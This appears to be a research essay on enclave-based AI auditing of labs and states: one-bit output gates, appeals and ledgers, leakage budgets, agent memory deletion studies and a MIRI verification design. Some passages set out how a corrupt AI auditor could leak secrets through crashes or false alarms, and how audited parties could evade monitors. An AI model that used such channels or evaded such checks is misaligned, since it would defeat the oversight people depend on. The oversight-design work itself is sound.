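Both systems narrow what the lab sees, much as an output gate does. However, neither announcement mentions a jointly signed scope, or an attestation that would let customers check what the monitor looks for. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that, before OpenAI published its technical paper, outsiders could not check whether the system worked as described. Customers who only want to keep their data private may be content with that, but a regulator who suspects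 the lab itself would most need the signed scope and the attestation.

### A weekly check, and why someone has to come back

The second use is an audit of the lab. A human evaluator from an independent group first gets access to the lab's data and part of its code, works out which questions are worth asking, and turns one of them into an automated check. Rinberg's example is a check for training on the chain of thought. The enclave then runs the check on a schedule and releases very little, perhaps one bit a week.

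This division of labour makes sense because a person who talks to engineers and reads internal documents might discover that the lab has a second scoring system nobody mentioned, while a model in an enclave can only answer the question it gets. METR has already placed a tester inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside groups would begin similar work at OpenAI.

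Repetition also helps with rare faults, such as one that affects 0.01% of episodes. An enclave that samples 600 reward-code inputs a week draws 31,200 in a year, so it has about a 96% chance of catching such a fault if the fault lasts all year. At 100 inputs a week, the chance is about 41%.

Even a long run of clean answers doesn't show that the lab is running nothing else. Rinberg distinguishes a positive commitment, which is evidence that the claimed process is running, from a negative commitment, which is evidence that no other process is. The weekly check supplies only the positive one. If the lab trained a second model on another cluster with different reward code, the check would not examine that code, and every "no" it sent would still be true.

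This can happen without anyone cheating. A lab might move its training to a new system in March and leave the old one running for a few small experiments. The check would keep reading the old system's logs and returning "no" every week, while all the important training ran on the new system.

Attestation can't close this gap because it only shows what runs inside one enclave. As Gloria Z explains, the machine's operator can start a second virtual machine beside it, with a different model and no monitoring. The two are isolated from each other by design, so the monitored one can't detect the other.

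The evaluator therefore has to return regularly to confirm that the existing checks are still connected to the systems the lab uses, and to look for new questions. Rinberg argues that the evaluator's access to the whole system supplies the negative commitment. That is true on the day of the visit if the access is complete, but it becomes less true as the lab changes its systems, which AI labs do quickly. An evaluator who comes once a year might be vouching for a training system that the lab retired months ago.

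The weekly check reduces how often an outside evaluator needs broad access, but the evaluator still can't forget what they have seen, so a contract has to protect the lab's trade secrets, as in an ordinary audit.

Some good questions also won't make good checks. To find out how a lab divides its computing power between projects, for instance, an auditor may need to know how the scheduling software works in practice. The files that the enclave receives may not contain that information, in which case a stronger model wouldn't help much.

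### Appeals

An automated check will sometimes raise a false alarm. Developers can appeal inside the enclave, under prompts that both sides have signed.

The flagged party has a fixed time to respond in one of two ways. It can make a small change to the data, such as correcting a typing error, and show that the flag disappears when the check runs again. Or it can propose a second question that explains the first result. For example, if the auditor thought a message referred to a public figure, the second question could establish that the name belongs to an internal product.

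Rinberg defends this procedure by arguing that a false alarm is a mistake, so some fact must exist that would reveal it. He concludes that the flagged party has exonerating evidence exactly when the flag is wrong. If so, the procedure should be able to settle nearly any dispute, and the parties can use a sensitive check that raises too many alarms, because innocent parties can clear themselves.

This works in easy cases. Suppose the auditor answers "yes" because a variable called "reasoning" reaches the reward code. If the variable really holds a reference solution that came with the task, the lab can propose a question about where its contents come from, which the auditor can answer from the code.

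But something may be true without leaving any evidence. If a lab routinely deleted two months of logs and the auditor treats the gap as suspicious, an innocent lab has no evidence to clear itself. Sometimes another person has the evidence, or it exists only in someone's mind. A log can record that an employee asked about remote access, but not why.

The reverse also fails, since a guilty party can invent evidence. A security consultant whose questions look like preparation for an attack could clear their name with a contract from the company they were testing. So could an attacker who typed up a contract that morning. The enclave can read the document but has no way to telephone the company. (Whether the records in an audit are genuine is a problem for the original check as well as for the appeal.)

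Some questions have no clear answer. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) presents a related system for such questions, in which an AI auditor reads a private codebase and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Another model, working for the outside party, asks it a series of questions and combines the answers into a verdict. Rowstron tried the system on the public code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The trial tested the auditor's judgement more than the system's secrecy, because the enclave was simulated and the auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

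The system did well on clear questions. When Rowstron gave it the wrong paper for each codebase, it answered "no" every time to whether the code implemented the paper. Three other questions asked whether the code was complete, of production quality and cryptographically correct. Those answers shouldn't depend on the paper, so the second experiment was in effect a rerun of these questions, and 18 answers changed. Rowstron puts this at less than 20%, which is right as a share of all 105 answers, but these three questions account for only 63 of them, so their rate is 29%. The changed verdicts were mostly borderline. A lab that receives a borderline "yes" may be innocent but have no evidence to clear itself, and might get a "no" by asking again.

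If the answer is only "yes", the lab also has to guess what to appeal against. Rowstron has a good solution, in which the auditor writes a full account of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the lab can open it. The outsider still gets one short answer, but the lab learns which file led to the "yes" and can show the account to a court. The drawback is that a dishonest lab also learns what gave it away.

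Sensitive checks can also produce many appeals. Suppose a business customer has 100,000 conversations a month, ten of which are real misuse, and the check wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The customer then has to contest about 1,000 false alarms so that the check can catch ten real cases. Most will be easy to clear, but clearing them takes time, and people who face a thousand alarms tend to stop reading them carefully.

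The commercial systems settle disputes differently. An OpenAI customer can appeal by choosing to share the relevant records, but this gives up the privacy the system was meant to protect. Anthropic sends flags to the customer, whose own staff confirm real misuse and clear false positives. This suits a bank worried about stolen passwords, but it would not work for auditing a lab, because the lab would be reviewing the flags raised against it.

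### The public ledger

A dishonest party can use appeals to keep submitting slightly different versions of its data until one passes. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of clearing a justified flag, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 65%.

The developers therefore add a public ledger. The enclave can add entries to it, but nobody can remove them. The ledger records every appeal and every rejection. When an appeal succeeds, a model in the enclave adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." An honest party's ledger would show an occasional correction, while a party that kept appealing in the hope of a pass would leave many rejections.

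This works only for attempts made inside the enclave. The auditor is an open model and the lab has signed the prompt, so a lab can run the same check on its own data outside the enclave, find the change that removes the flag and then appeal once. The ledger would show only one correction. Monitored customers would find this harder, because the lab's exact question can stay hidden from them. A plan could also have the enclave choose at random among several auditor models, so that a change has to work on all of them.

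### The leakage budget

Each answer gives something away, and the parties can calculate in advance how much it could be in the worst case. Suppose the gate permits k different outputs and the auditor runs n times. The first run can end in k ways. For each of these the second can also end in k ways, and so on, so the whole series has kⁿ possible outcomes. Someone who sees only the answers can't distinguish more than kⁿ versions of the lab's secrets. Since one bit is enough to tell two possibilities apart, the leakage budget is

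log₂(kⁿ) = n × log₂(k) bits.

The limit holds even if the auditor is corrupt or the regulator chooses each question based on earlier answers, because neither adds to the number of possible outcomes. It assumes that only the answers get out. If their timing varies, that can reveal information too. Rowstron suggests a constant delay before every answer, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this.

| Frequency | Permitted answers | Bits per answer | Bits per year |
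|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | yes, no | 1 | 52 |
| Once a week | yes, no, cannot tell | 1.58 | 82 |
| Twenty a day | yes, no | 1 | 7,300 |
| Twenty a day | yes, no, cannot tell | 1.58 | about 11,600 |

If the regulator can see a crash, a gate that passes only "yes" or "no" has three possible outputs, and a corrupt auditor could crash on purpose to send the third. Rowstron allows for this by including "error" among the four permitted answers, so each answer can reveal up to two bits and a session of 40 questions up to 80.

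These are tiny amounts next to a large model's weights. If each of GLM-5.1's 744 billion parameters takes up eight bits, the weights come to about six trillion bits. Getting them out through the gate at 7,300 bits a year would take more than 800 million years. A lab that agrees to a budget of this kind needn't worry about its weights leaking through the answers.

Smaller secrets are less safe. Many encryption keys are 256 bits long, and someone who may ask anything can extract one by asking whether each bit in turn is a 1. Rowstron describes this attack and relies on a limit of 40 questions to prevent it, but the limit applies to each session, so seven sessions would be enough. At twenty questions a day, it would take 13 days. A signed plan is a better defence here than a small limit on questions, because no lab would agree to a plan that included these ones. A year at twenty questions a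 day yields 7,300 bits, or about 900 characters of plain text, which is easily enough for the formula behind a new training method.

The public ledger can also leak more information than the budget allows, because its summaries are free text written by a model that has read the private data. Five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry 66 bits, more than a year of weekly yes-or-no answers. For the calculation to hold, the parties should replace the summaries with a short list of standard reasons and count every entry against the budget.

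Even a one-bit answer can reveal some secrets in full. A rival may want to know only whether a lab has got a certain training technique to work, and a "yes" could decide what the rival works on for the next year. The lab can refuse to sign a question that asks about the technique, but it has less protection against a corrupt auditor that uses a false alarm to signal that the technique works. The lab would appeal and win, but by then the rival would have seen the signal. Having five models from different developers vote on the answer would make such a signal harder to arrange.

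Even a single audit with a single answer can reveal up to one bit, so reducing the number of answers can't bring the limit below that. To go lower, the gate would have to falsify some answers at random. If it reversed one in ten, each answer could reveal at most about 0.53 bits, but the regulator would receive the opposite of the auditor's finding one time in ten.

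## Agents that must delete a secret: what forgetting takes and how it is checked

A leakage budget limits only what an audit's answers reveal, so the lab also needs to know that the auditor has forgotten everything else it learned. Economists have worked out what this kind of forgetting is worth, in work about inventors rather than AI labs.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it, and a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. Economists Kenneth Arrow and Richard Nelson identified this disclosure paradox around 1960. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer let ships find their longitude. Once Harrison had shown officials the clock, they had little reason to pay him, and according to the paper he waited forty years for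 his reward. A non-disclosure agreement helps only if the inventor notices the misuse, can prove it and can afford to sue.

Their remedy is to send two AI agents into an enclave, one for each side.

1. The seller gives its agent the invention, and the buyer gives its agent a budget.
2. Inside the enclave, the seller's agent reveals the invention. The buyer's agent assesses it, and the two bargain over a price.
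3. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
4. If either agent walks away, or an agreed time runs out, the enclave deletes the whole session.

An AI audit would always end with the auditor deleting the secret, after it has sent out a "yes" or a "no". *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) simulated an earlier version of this idea, a marketplace where agents inspect information before buying and then forget it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) later added a working server.

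If a seller proves a few facts about an invention and hides the rest, the buyer doesn't know which questions to ask. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants a forklift. The seller proves that the product lifts 10,000 pounds and uses very little petrol, so the buyer pays for it, but the product is an elephant. This is also a reason to let an AI auditor read everything, even if it may answer only one question.

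In the model, an invention is worth ω, a number between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. A seller who keeps the invention earns α₀ω, where α₀ is the share of its value that the seller can realise alone. Without an enclave, a buyer who has seen the invention does best by taking it and paying nothing. The seller expects this and reveals nothing, so the seller earns α₀ω and the buyer earns zero. Inside the enclave the buyer can't take the invention, and the agents split the gain from a deal equally. The price is then

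P = θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2.

Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with the buyer's backing and $400,000 without it. Then α₀ is 0.4. The seller receives $700,000 and the buyer keeps $300,000. Both do better than they would without the enclave.

Real agents misjudge prices, so Stephenson and colleagues model a buyer's agent whose offer misses the right price by a random amount, equally likely to be too high or too low. When it offers too little, the seller's agent refuses, so half the deals fall through. When it offers too much, the buyer overpays, but never by more than the budget allows. With θ at 0.6 and no budget cap, the buyer stops gaining once errors can be as large as 0.4, or 40% of the value of the best possible invention. With a cap set at the right price for the best invention, the buyer gains until errors can reach 0.6. Audits have no equivalent of this cap, because there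 is no way to limit the size of the error in a wrong "no".

### How valuable a secret an enclave can hold

The enclave may fail too. Stephenson and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the secret among enclaves run by different companies, so that any k of them together can rebuild it and fewer than k cannot. If k companies conspire, each gains ω/k when nobody notices and loses C when somebody does. With p as the chance of detection, theft doesn't pay as long as (1 − p)ω/k is no more than pC. This sets a ceiling on the value of a secret that the enclaves can protect:

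Φ = k × p × C / (1 − p).

For three conspirators out of five companies, they put the chance of detection at 4.4% and each company's loss at $7.5 billion in future business, which gives a ceiling of about $1 billion. They call their assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result depends heavily on them. The 4.4% assumes that bigger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to spot. If each company instead ran a separate 0.5% risk of detection, the ceiling would be about $340 million. With only one enclave company, as in Auditor in a Box, it would be about $38 million, and lower still if that company were a small hosting firm with far less than $7.5 billion to lose. A leading lab's training methods could well be worth more than any of these figures.

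Splitting a secret also protects it better in storage than in use. An agent has to read the invention in one piece, so some enclave has to hold all of it for a while. The alternative is to run the agent as a multi-party computation, which is still very slow.

A seller whose invention is worth more than the ceiling can still gain something by revealing only part of it. This doesn't work for a lab in an audit, because if the lab shows the auditor only some of its training code, the regulator still doesn't know what the rest does.

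### Forgetting that the other side can see

In the model, forgetting persuades the seller to negotiate only because the seller can verify it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) makes this explicit by treating forgetting as a pill that other people can watch someone take. In one example, a shopkeeper meets the same customer on two days. A shopkeeper who remembers will charge more on the second day if the customer bought on the first, so the customer is less willing to buy on the first day. If the most the customer will pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a shopkeeper who remembers earns 0.45 on average over the two days, compared with 0.50 for one who is known to forget.

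Forgetting can therefore benefit the one who forgets. A regulator can benefit in a similar way, because a lab will show more to an auditor that it knows will forget. Attestation lets the lab check beforehand that the enclave's code ends by deleting everything.

The agent inside can't make that check itself. A model performs the same calculation in an enclave as on an ordinary server, so it can only judge from the text in its context window. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how much this matters. They had noticed that language models playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in such an enclave, although they should have been able to speak more freely there.

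In the main experiment, an agent selling one of ten inventions answered a buyer's enquiry. Bottazzi and Park varied what the agent learned about its surroundings and ran ten models five times on each case. Another model scored how much each of the 2,000 replies revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the seller's agent learned | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
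| It is in an enclave | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and an attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation check fails | 0.091 |

In theory, a rational seller reveals nothing without an enclave and everything inside one. These agents revealed a good deal without protection and withheld more than half with it. On average, the claim of an enclave alone affected disclosure more than a passed check, which led some models to disclose more and others less. After a passed check, Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each disclosed about 71% less than after the claim alone. After a failed check, all ten models disclosed less, by between 40% and 99%.

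The experiment used no real enclave, and the check was just a tool that returned true or false. This is a fair test of the agents, because even a genuine attestation reaches a model as text. With a real enclave, nobody outside could have read the replies to score them. The models are now several generations old, and newer ones may weigh the evidence better, but they will still depend on what someone puts in the context window.

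People and fixed code therefore have to verify the attestation before any secret goes in, and the agent should have no part in that decision. Someone could also plant a false warning in a lab's files that the attestation had failed, and an auditor that reacted like these sellers might then leave something out of its finding.

### Where an audit leaves traces

An attestation shows that the agreed deletion code is running, but that code can miss copies of the secret stored in places its writers did not consider.

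| Place | What can stay there | What clearing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The records the auditor read and its reasoning about them | Ending the session |
| Cached computations | Intermediate results for text already read, kept to save time | Discarding the whole cache |
| Scratch files | Notes, extracts, test scripts and their output | Wiping the disk, or destroying the key to an encrypted one |
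| Memory stores | Summaries, extracted facts, search indexes and backups of all these | Giving the auditor no lasting memory |
| Logs | Prompts, tool calls and error messages | Keeping them inside the enclave and erasing them with it |
| Accelerator memory | Data from the last run on the graphics chip | Clearing or restarting the chip between audits |
| Updated weights | Anything that later training used | Never training on audit material |
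| The answer | Whatever the output gate let through | Nothing, since nobody can recall it |

Some of these copies are hard to recognize, such as the lists of numbers that a search index stores for each text, from which much of the text can be reconstructed. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a memory can also survive in shared stores, in "lessons" that an agent has drawn from its experience, and in audit records. Even the pattern of deletions can reveal information, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out.

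Logs are easy to overlook because they may belong to someone else. If the auditor calls a model over the internet, as in Rowstron's trial, the model's provider may keep a record. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that an outside party's acknowledgement of a deletion request doesn't verify that it deleted anything.

### What happens when an assistant deletes one thing

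Most of the evidence on forgetting comes from assistants with long-term memory, whose users sometimes ask them to remove a particular fact. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, propose a strict standard under which the agent must afterwards behave like an identical agent that never saw the fact. They tested this on 280 episodes in which an agent picked up a fact and then used it in answers, summaries or plans.

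Deleting the stored record made no difference, and the agent still revealed the secret in 86% to 100% of episodes, depending on the type of task. When the agent was told to forget the secret, at least one of six probes still extracted it every time, although the instruction had seemed to work better than deletion before the researchers tried the probes. One probe asked the agent what it had been told to forget. Removing only the secret's own part of the cached computations left leaks in up to 93% of episodes, because the model had computed the cache for the later text with the secret in its context.

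A further test checked whether a withdrawn preference could still affect an agent's choices without appearing in its output. The agent chose between two similar suppliers, one of which the user had ruled out and then allowed again. An agent that had never heard of the preference avoided that supplier 32% of the time. One that had lost the original message but kept its own notes avoided it 80% of the time and never mentioned why. Similarly, an AI auditor with leftover notes might go straight to a certain file at a second lab because of what it had found at the first, and a search of its output for the first lab's secrets would find nothing.

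*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) also compared each agent with an otherwise identical agent that had never seen the secret. After the original message was deleted, one direct question recovered the secret from the first agent in about two thirds of cases, and never from the second. The test always left a summary containing a word-for-word copy of the secret, so this figure measures how often a model reveals a surviving copy, not how often real products leave one. A second test, more worrying for trade secrets, left no complete copy, only the secret's parts in separate records and a public rule for joining them. Three models still rebuilt the exact secret in 62% to 99% of cases.

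Destroying an encryption key can make copies of a secret unreadable even if nobody has located them. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a language model write memories of the conversations. They then had the system forget the secrets and gave an attacker every file and all the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. When each item had its own key and the system destroyed the keys to the forgotten messages, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had copied the secrets into its own notes.

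Their own method reduced this to zero. It computes each note's key from the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote the note. Destroying one message's key therefore makes every note written with that message in context unreadable, including harmless notes and copies in old backups. If a note draws on f messages and the user forgets a random share p of all messages, the note survives with a probability of about (1 − p)ᶠ. At p = 1%, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, compared with 37% for one based on a hundred. In the experiment, forgetting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the notes when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time.

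Commercial assistants also leak information after deletion, though much less than these laboratory systems. In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou told five assistants about invented people, deleted all the memories and chats, and then asked about those people (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026). The average leakage rate was 17.8% for ChatGPT, 15.4% for Replika, 10.4% for Copilot, 3.7% for Gemini and 2.1% for Claude. Some of the leaked details, such as relationship status or alcohol use, are easier to guess than a door code, so some of this leakage may be lucky guesses. They also found that the memory pages shown to users left out about a fifth of the personal attributes that the assistants revealed when asked directly, so users and regulators can't confirm deletion by checking those pages.

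Deleting a secret may hide its content without hiding that something was deleted. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, removed single exchanges from the stored computations of a model whose weights stay fixed. The model then gave the deleted answer in 15 of 96 conversations, compared with 13 when it had never stored the exchange and 54 when Ramesh only told it to forget. But a statistical attack on the answer probabilities did better than chance, on all 16 records tested, at telling edited memory from memory that had never held the record.

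### Resetting a model and retraining one

All these systems try to remove one thing and keep the rest, because a user who deletes a door code still wants the assistant to know their birthday. An AI auditor doesn't need to remember anything after the audit, so the enclave can erase everything and reload the same weights. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) treats a model that starts every interaction from a clean state as the best configuration for deletion, and in Yao and colleagues' tests, nothing leaked on any probe after a full reset.

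A long audit will need notes, since a lab's records won't fit into one context window. The notes can be stored on a disk encrypted with a key that exists only inside the enclave, so the lab needs assurance that one short key, rather than thousands of files, is gone. The working memory of the processor and graphics chip must be cleared separately, because it holds the data unencrypted while the audit runs.

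This works only because the audit doesn't change the auditor's weights. If someone trains the auditor on what it has read, the secret is spread over billions of weights and there is no separate record to delete. Machine unlearning research tries to undo such training. Xu and colleagues describe a strict standard, under which the resulting model should be statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the data. The sure way to meet it is to retrain from scratch without the data, which is rarely affordable for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the weights until the model stops producing the unwanted material, but the weights may still contain it.

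Developers will be somewhat tempted to train auditors on past cases, since a stateless auditor starts every audit with no experience of earlier ones. One alternative is to store what the auditor learns in a database, where people can delete entries. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) studied a model trained to look facts up instead of memorising them. After 12,228 deletions, the model returned the deleted answer 0.11% of the time without the database. With the database switched on, it returned deleted answers in 0.7% to 13.6% of cases, depending on how the database was built, because neighbouring entries pointed to them. That rate may be acceptable for facts such as capital cities, but probably not for two rival labs' training methods. Putting general lessons in the auditor's instructions seems safer, since the next lab can read them and object.

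### Questioning an auditor that remembers nothing

Suppose the auditor answers "no", and a year later a whistleblower shows that the reward code did receive the chain of thought. The auditor may have made a mistake, the lab may have given it doctored files, or the question may have had a loophole. A human auditor could explain what they looked at and produce their working papers, but the AI auditor can do neither because it has forgotten the audit, as everyone asked it to.

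Designers of ordinary AI agents face a similar choice between keeping records and deleting them. Developers want full records of what an agent did so that they can find out what went wrong, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that some systems can't lawfully or safely keep them. It suggests blanking out sensitive fields, keeping records for a shorter time or irreversibly deleting certain kinds of event. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) instead describes a memory system that keeps every past version unaltered for auditing and leaves outdated ones out of normal searches, so they are hidden but not deleted. Yao and colleagues' method for removing a single fact replays the session without it, so it also needs a log of the original session, including the fact.

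People can recreate an AI auditor, which is an advantage over a human witness. If the lab still has the records and their hash matches the one it published at the time, the parties can load the same model with the same prompt and random numbers and run it again, this time with more agreed questions. In Yao and colleagues' tests, all 450 such repetitions matched word for word. Different hardware could still change a borderline answer. The bigger weakness is that only the lab holds the records. A hash would reveal a change to them but couldn't restore any that the lab had lost.

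The compromise is to keep a sealed record. Before the enclave erases itself, it encrypts the auditor's notes, the list of files it opened, and ideally the files themselves. It publishes a hash of this package, again mixed with a secret random number. The parties store the package and split its key, perhaps so that any two of the lab, the regulator and an arbitrator can open it. In Rowstron's simpler version, only the lab can read the auditor's reasoning, so a lab that would lose the dispute could refuse to open the record.

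The parties could limit the damage from a dispute by opening the package inside a new enclave. A second auditor would read it and answer another narrow question, such as whether the first auditor ever opened the file that the whistleblower named. This check would use one more bit of the leakage budget and establish what the first auditor had read and written, though a model's written reasoning isn't always the real reason for its answer.

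Keeping a sealed record loses much of the protection that forgetting was supposed to provide. The lab's secrets now exist in a second place, and their safety depends on the key holders for as long as the package exists. Two of them might collude, or a court might order them to open it. Under the two-of-three rule, the regulator and the arbitrator can read the lab's code without its consent. Outsiders may also learn something from an unopened package. The encrypted memories that Ameur and colleagues designed still reveal their sizes, creation times and which ones derive from which, and an unusually large audit record could suggest that the auditor had found something. Padding every package to the same size would prevent that.

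The parties can also agree on a date for destroying the key, though this works only if no key holder has kept a copy or already decrypted the contents. A lab will want an early date because its methods are most valuable while they are new, while a regulator will want a later one because whistleblowers often take years to come forward and nobody can reopen the case once the key is gone.

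## AI inspectors for agreements between states

Unlike a lab and its regulator, rival governments have no court that both must obey if they disagree about an audit, and each has good reason to think that the other would use an audit for spying. Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the computation used to train any AI model. Neither will show the other its models, but neither will keep to the cap for long without some evidence that the other is doing the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft of such an agreement, led by the two countries, with verification as a central part.

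### Fixed tests, people or AI

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study how states could check compliance with rules on AI projects that occupy thousands of chips for several months. They compare three ways to examine the models, data and code that a state declares. With hard-coded tests, the two sides fix every step of the analysis in advance, so the test writers have to foresee whatever the other state might submit. Human auditors can design new tests as they go, but they may take home knowledge of every intermediate result they see. AI auditors can do this too, and their memory can be wiped afterwards.

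In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe what it might take to stop human assessors from leaking secrets they remember. A mild version bans the assessors from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In the extreme version, the assessors live and work for years at a site with no connection to the outside world, except that they send out one bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag visible from far away. Harack and colleagues think the extreme version would usually be unworkable, and would reserve it for a dispute that might otherwise end the agreement. They also note that the inspecting state would trust a person's judgement somewhat more than a fully automated one.

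Baker and colleagues saw the advantage of memory wiping, but they designed their technical proposals to work even if neither human nor AI auditors were available. In July 2025 it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough, and running them raises additional security problems. Designing a scheme to work without auditors also loses nothing if they become available later, because an AI auditor can run any test written as fixed code. AI agents have since become much more capable. Their reliability is harder to judge, because a government could put great effort into text that misleads the auditor, and both states would also need to trust whoever trained it.

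Fixed code may be enough to check a limit on computation, but other rules need more judgement. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists some that the two countries might adopt, such as requiring models to keep a readable chain of thought and banning their use in covert influence campaigns. A simple program can compare a model's fingerprint with a list of approved models, but someone has to read a set of conversations to decide whether they belong to an influence campaign.

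### The real model and the whole record

An AI auditor in a sealed room can judge only the records it receives. The audited state might hand over a harmless model in place of the real one, or leave out a secret training run. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims, all of which must be true.

| Claim | How a state could cheat | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The other side knows about every large group of AI chips | Build a hidden data centre | Tracking chips from the factory, satellite images, whistleblowers |
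| The declared work accounts for all the time on the known chips | Run an extra training job and leave it out | Network monitoring, power meters |
| The chips really did the declared work | Submit false records | Running a sample of the work again |
| The declared work obeys the rules | Hope that nobody notices a violation | Fixed tests, human or AI auditors |

An AI auditor mainly helps to check the last claim. A state that wants to cheat will fake whichever claim is easiest, so even an excellent auditor adds little if nobody has counted the state's chips.

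To check the second claim, the inspecting state adds up computing time. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the declared jobs account for only 6 million, the audited state has to explain the other 1.2 million. It could hide a secret job by claiming that the declared ones ran slowly, so the inspectors also need to know how fast each job should have run. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

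It is easier to check that the declared model is the one actually in use. The auditor takes a recorded request, runs it through the declared weights and compares the result with the recorded answer. Over many requests, a different model would almost certainly produce answers that don't match. The state could still be running another model elsewhere, so the auditor must also check that the declared work accounts for all the computing time.

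Finding hidden data centres is mostly a job for people. Baker and colleagues point out that a large AI project involves many possible whistleblowers. The technical papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors. There will be fewer possible whistleblowers if AI systems take over the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train such systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. A government could remove this training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and might reveal it.

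### The MIRI design

An enclave protects both sides only if both trust the maker of its chip. China is unlikely to trust Nvidia that far, and the United States is unlikely to trust Huawei. Cankaya notes that researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of trace chemicals in its silicon, without adding any circuits that a microscope might reveal. The MIRI design, which is still a working draft, therefore avoids complex chips that both sides would have to trust.

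1. Record the traffic. Network taps, simple devices that copy what passes through a cable, sit on the links between a group of AI servers and the outside. Nobody can reprogram them.

2. Commit to the record. The taps turn the traffic into hashes and send these to both states. The audited state keeps the traffic itself, and repeats the calculation to make sure that the taps send nothing else.

3. Pick a sample. The inspecting state chooses some of the hashes at random, perhaps months later, and the audited state has to produce the matching records. It can't prepare a clean set, because it committed to all the records before it knew which ones the other side would choose.

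4. Run the work again. The records go into an air-gapped room in the audited state's own data centre, cut off from outside networks apart from a few links that both sides watch. At least three small computer clusters repeat the recorded work. The audited state trusts one, the inspecting state another and a third party the last.

5. Judge the work. An AI auditor, or other agreed software, decides whether it obeyed the rules.

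6. Release a limited answer. The clusters compare their verdicts, and no verdict leaves the room unless they agree. The audited state's equipment then sends the answer on as a fresh signal, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light.

Both sides need to inspect only the parts that route the signals, such as splitters made of fused glass fibre. These contain no logic, so they can't run a hidden program. Fast AI chips are harder, because the clusters need them to repeat the work and neither side can fully check them. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer give the fast chip the recorded input but withhold the answer that the audited state claims, so that a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

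For the clusters to repeat the work exactly, the audited state has to record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes constantly while a model is answering requests, so the extra record-keeping is small.

Training is harder to monitor than everyday use, which is a problem for agreements that limit training. A model that answers requests can run on a few hundred chips, with taps around them. A training run may spread over a whole data centre, whose chips exchange enormous amounts of data. The taps must either surround the entire cluster or sample much faster links inside it, and engineers have yet to show that they can do this cheaply at scale.

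A state could also try to send data past the taps by radio or through power lines. Cankaya aims to keep the data rate of such channels below kilobits per second. At a thousand bits per second, it would take nearly 190 years to send out the weights of a model the size of GLM-5.1, but only moments to send a short text.

### How the auditor's machines forget

In this design, the inspecting state's own computer reads the audited state's secrets. During the audit, the computer stays in a guarded room and can send out only an answer that the other clusters confirm, which keeps the secrets inside. Before anyone removes the computer, the audited state will want proof that it no longer holds the secrets.

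Cankaya describes a method of wiping memory that could provide this, although the paper discusses it mainly as a check on the audited state's servers. Someone fills the machine's entire memory with incompressible random data, then requests pieces from unpredictable places, which the machine must return quickly. If the machine still holds any earlier data, it must have dropped some of the random data to make room. Wiping a whole group of servers this way would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their disks.

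Random questions would soon expose a machine that had kept a large file, such as a set of weights, but would almost never expose one that had kept a 256-bit encryption key. To detect the key as well, the audited state could ask for one hash of the entire memory, mixed with a new random number. Some disks also have spare capacity that ordinary erasure can't reach, and Cankaya leaves open how a cheat might use it, so destroying the disks would be safer.

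The auditor's answers also need a limit on how much information they can carry. If the auditor can mark any of 460 records as suspicious, it can send out up to 460 bits, compared with one bit for a single verdict on the whole batch. Deliberate breakdowns count toward the limit too, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on how many to tolerate.

### How many records to check

The sum is the same as for the samples of reward-code inputs. If a share p of the records break the rules, n random checks find at least one of them with probability

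1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of records are in violation, 100 checks have a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of finding at least one violation. The inspecting state needs about 460 checks to raise that probability to 99%. The total number of records makes almost no difference. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day, so 460 checks would cover one request in 37 million.

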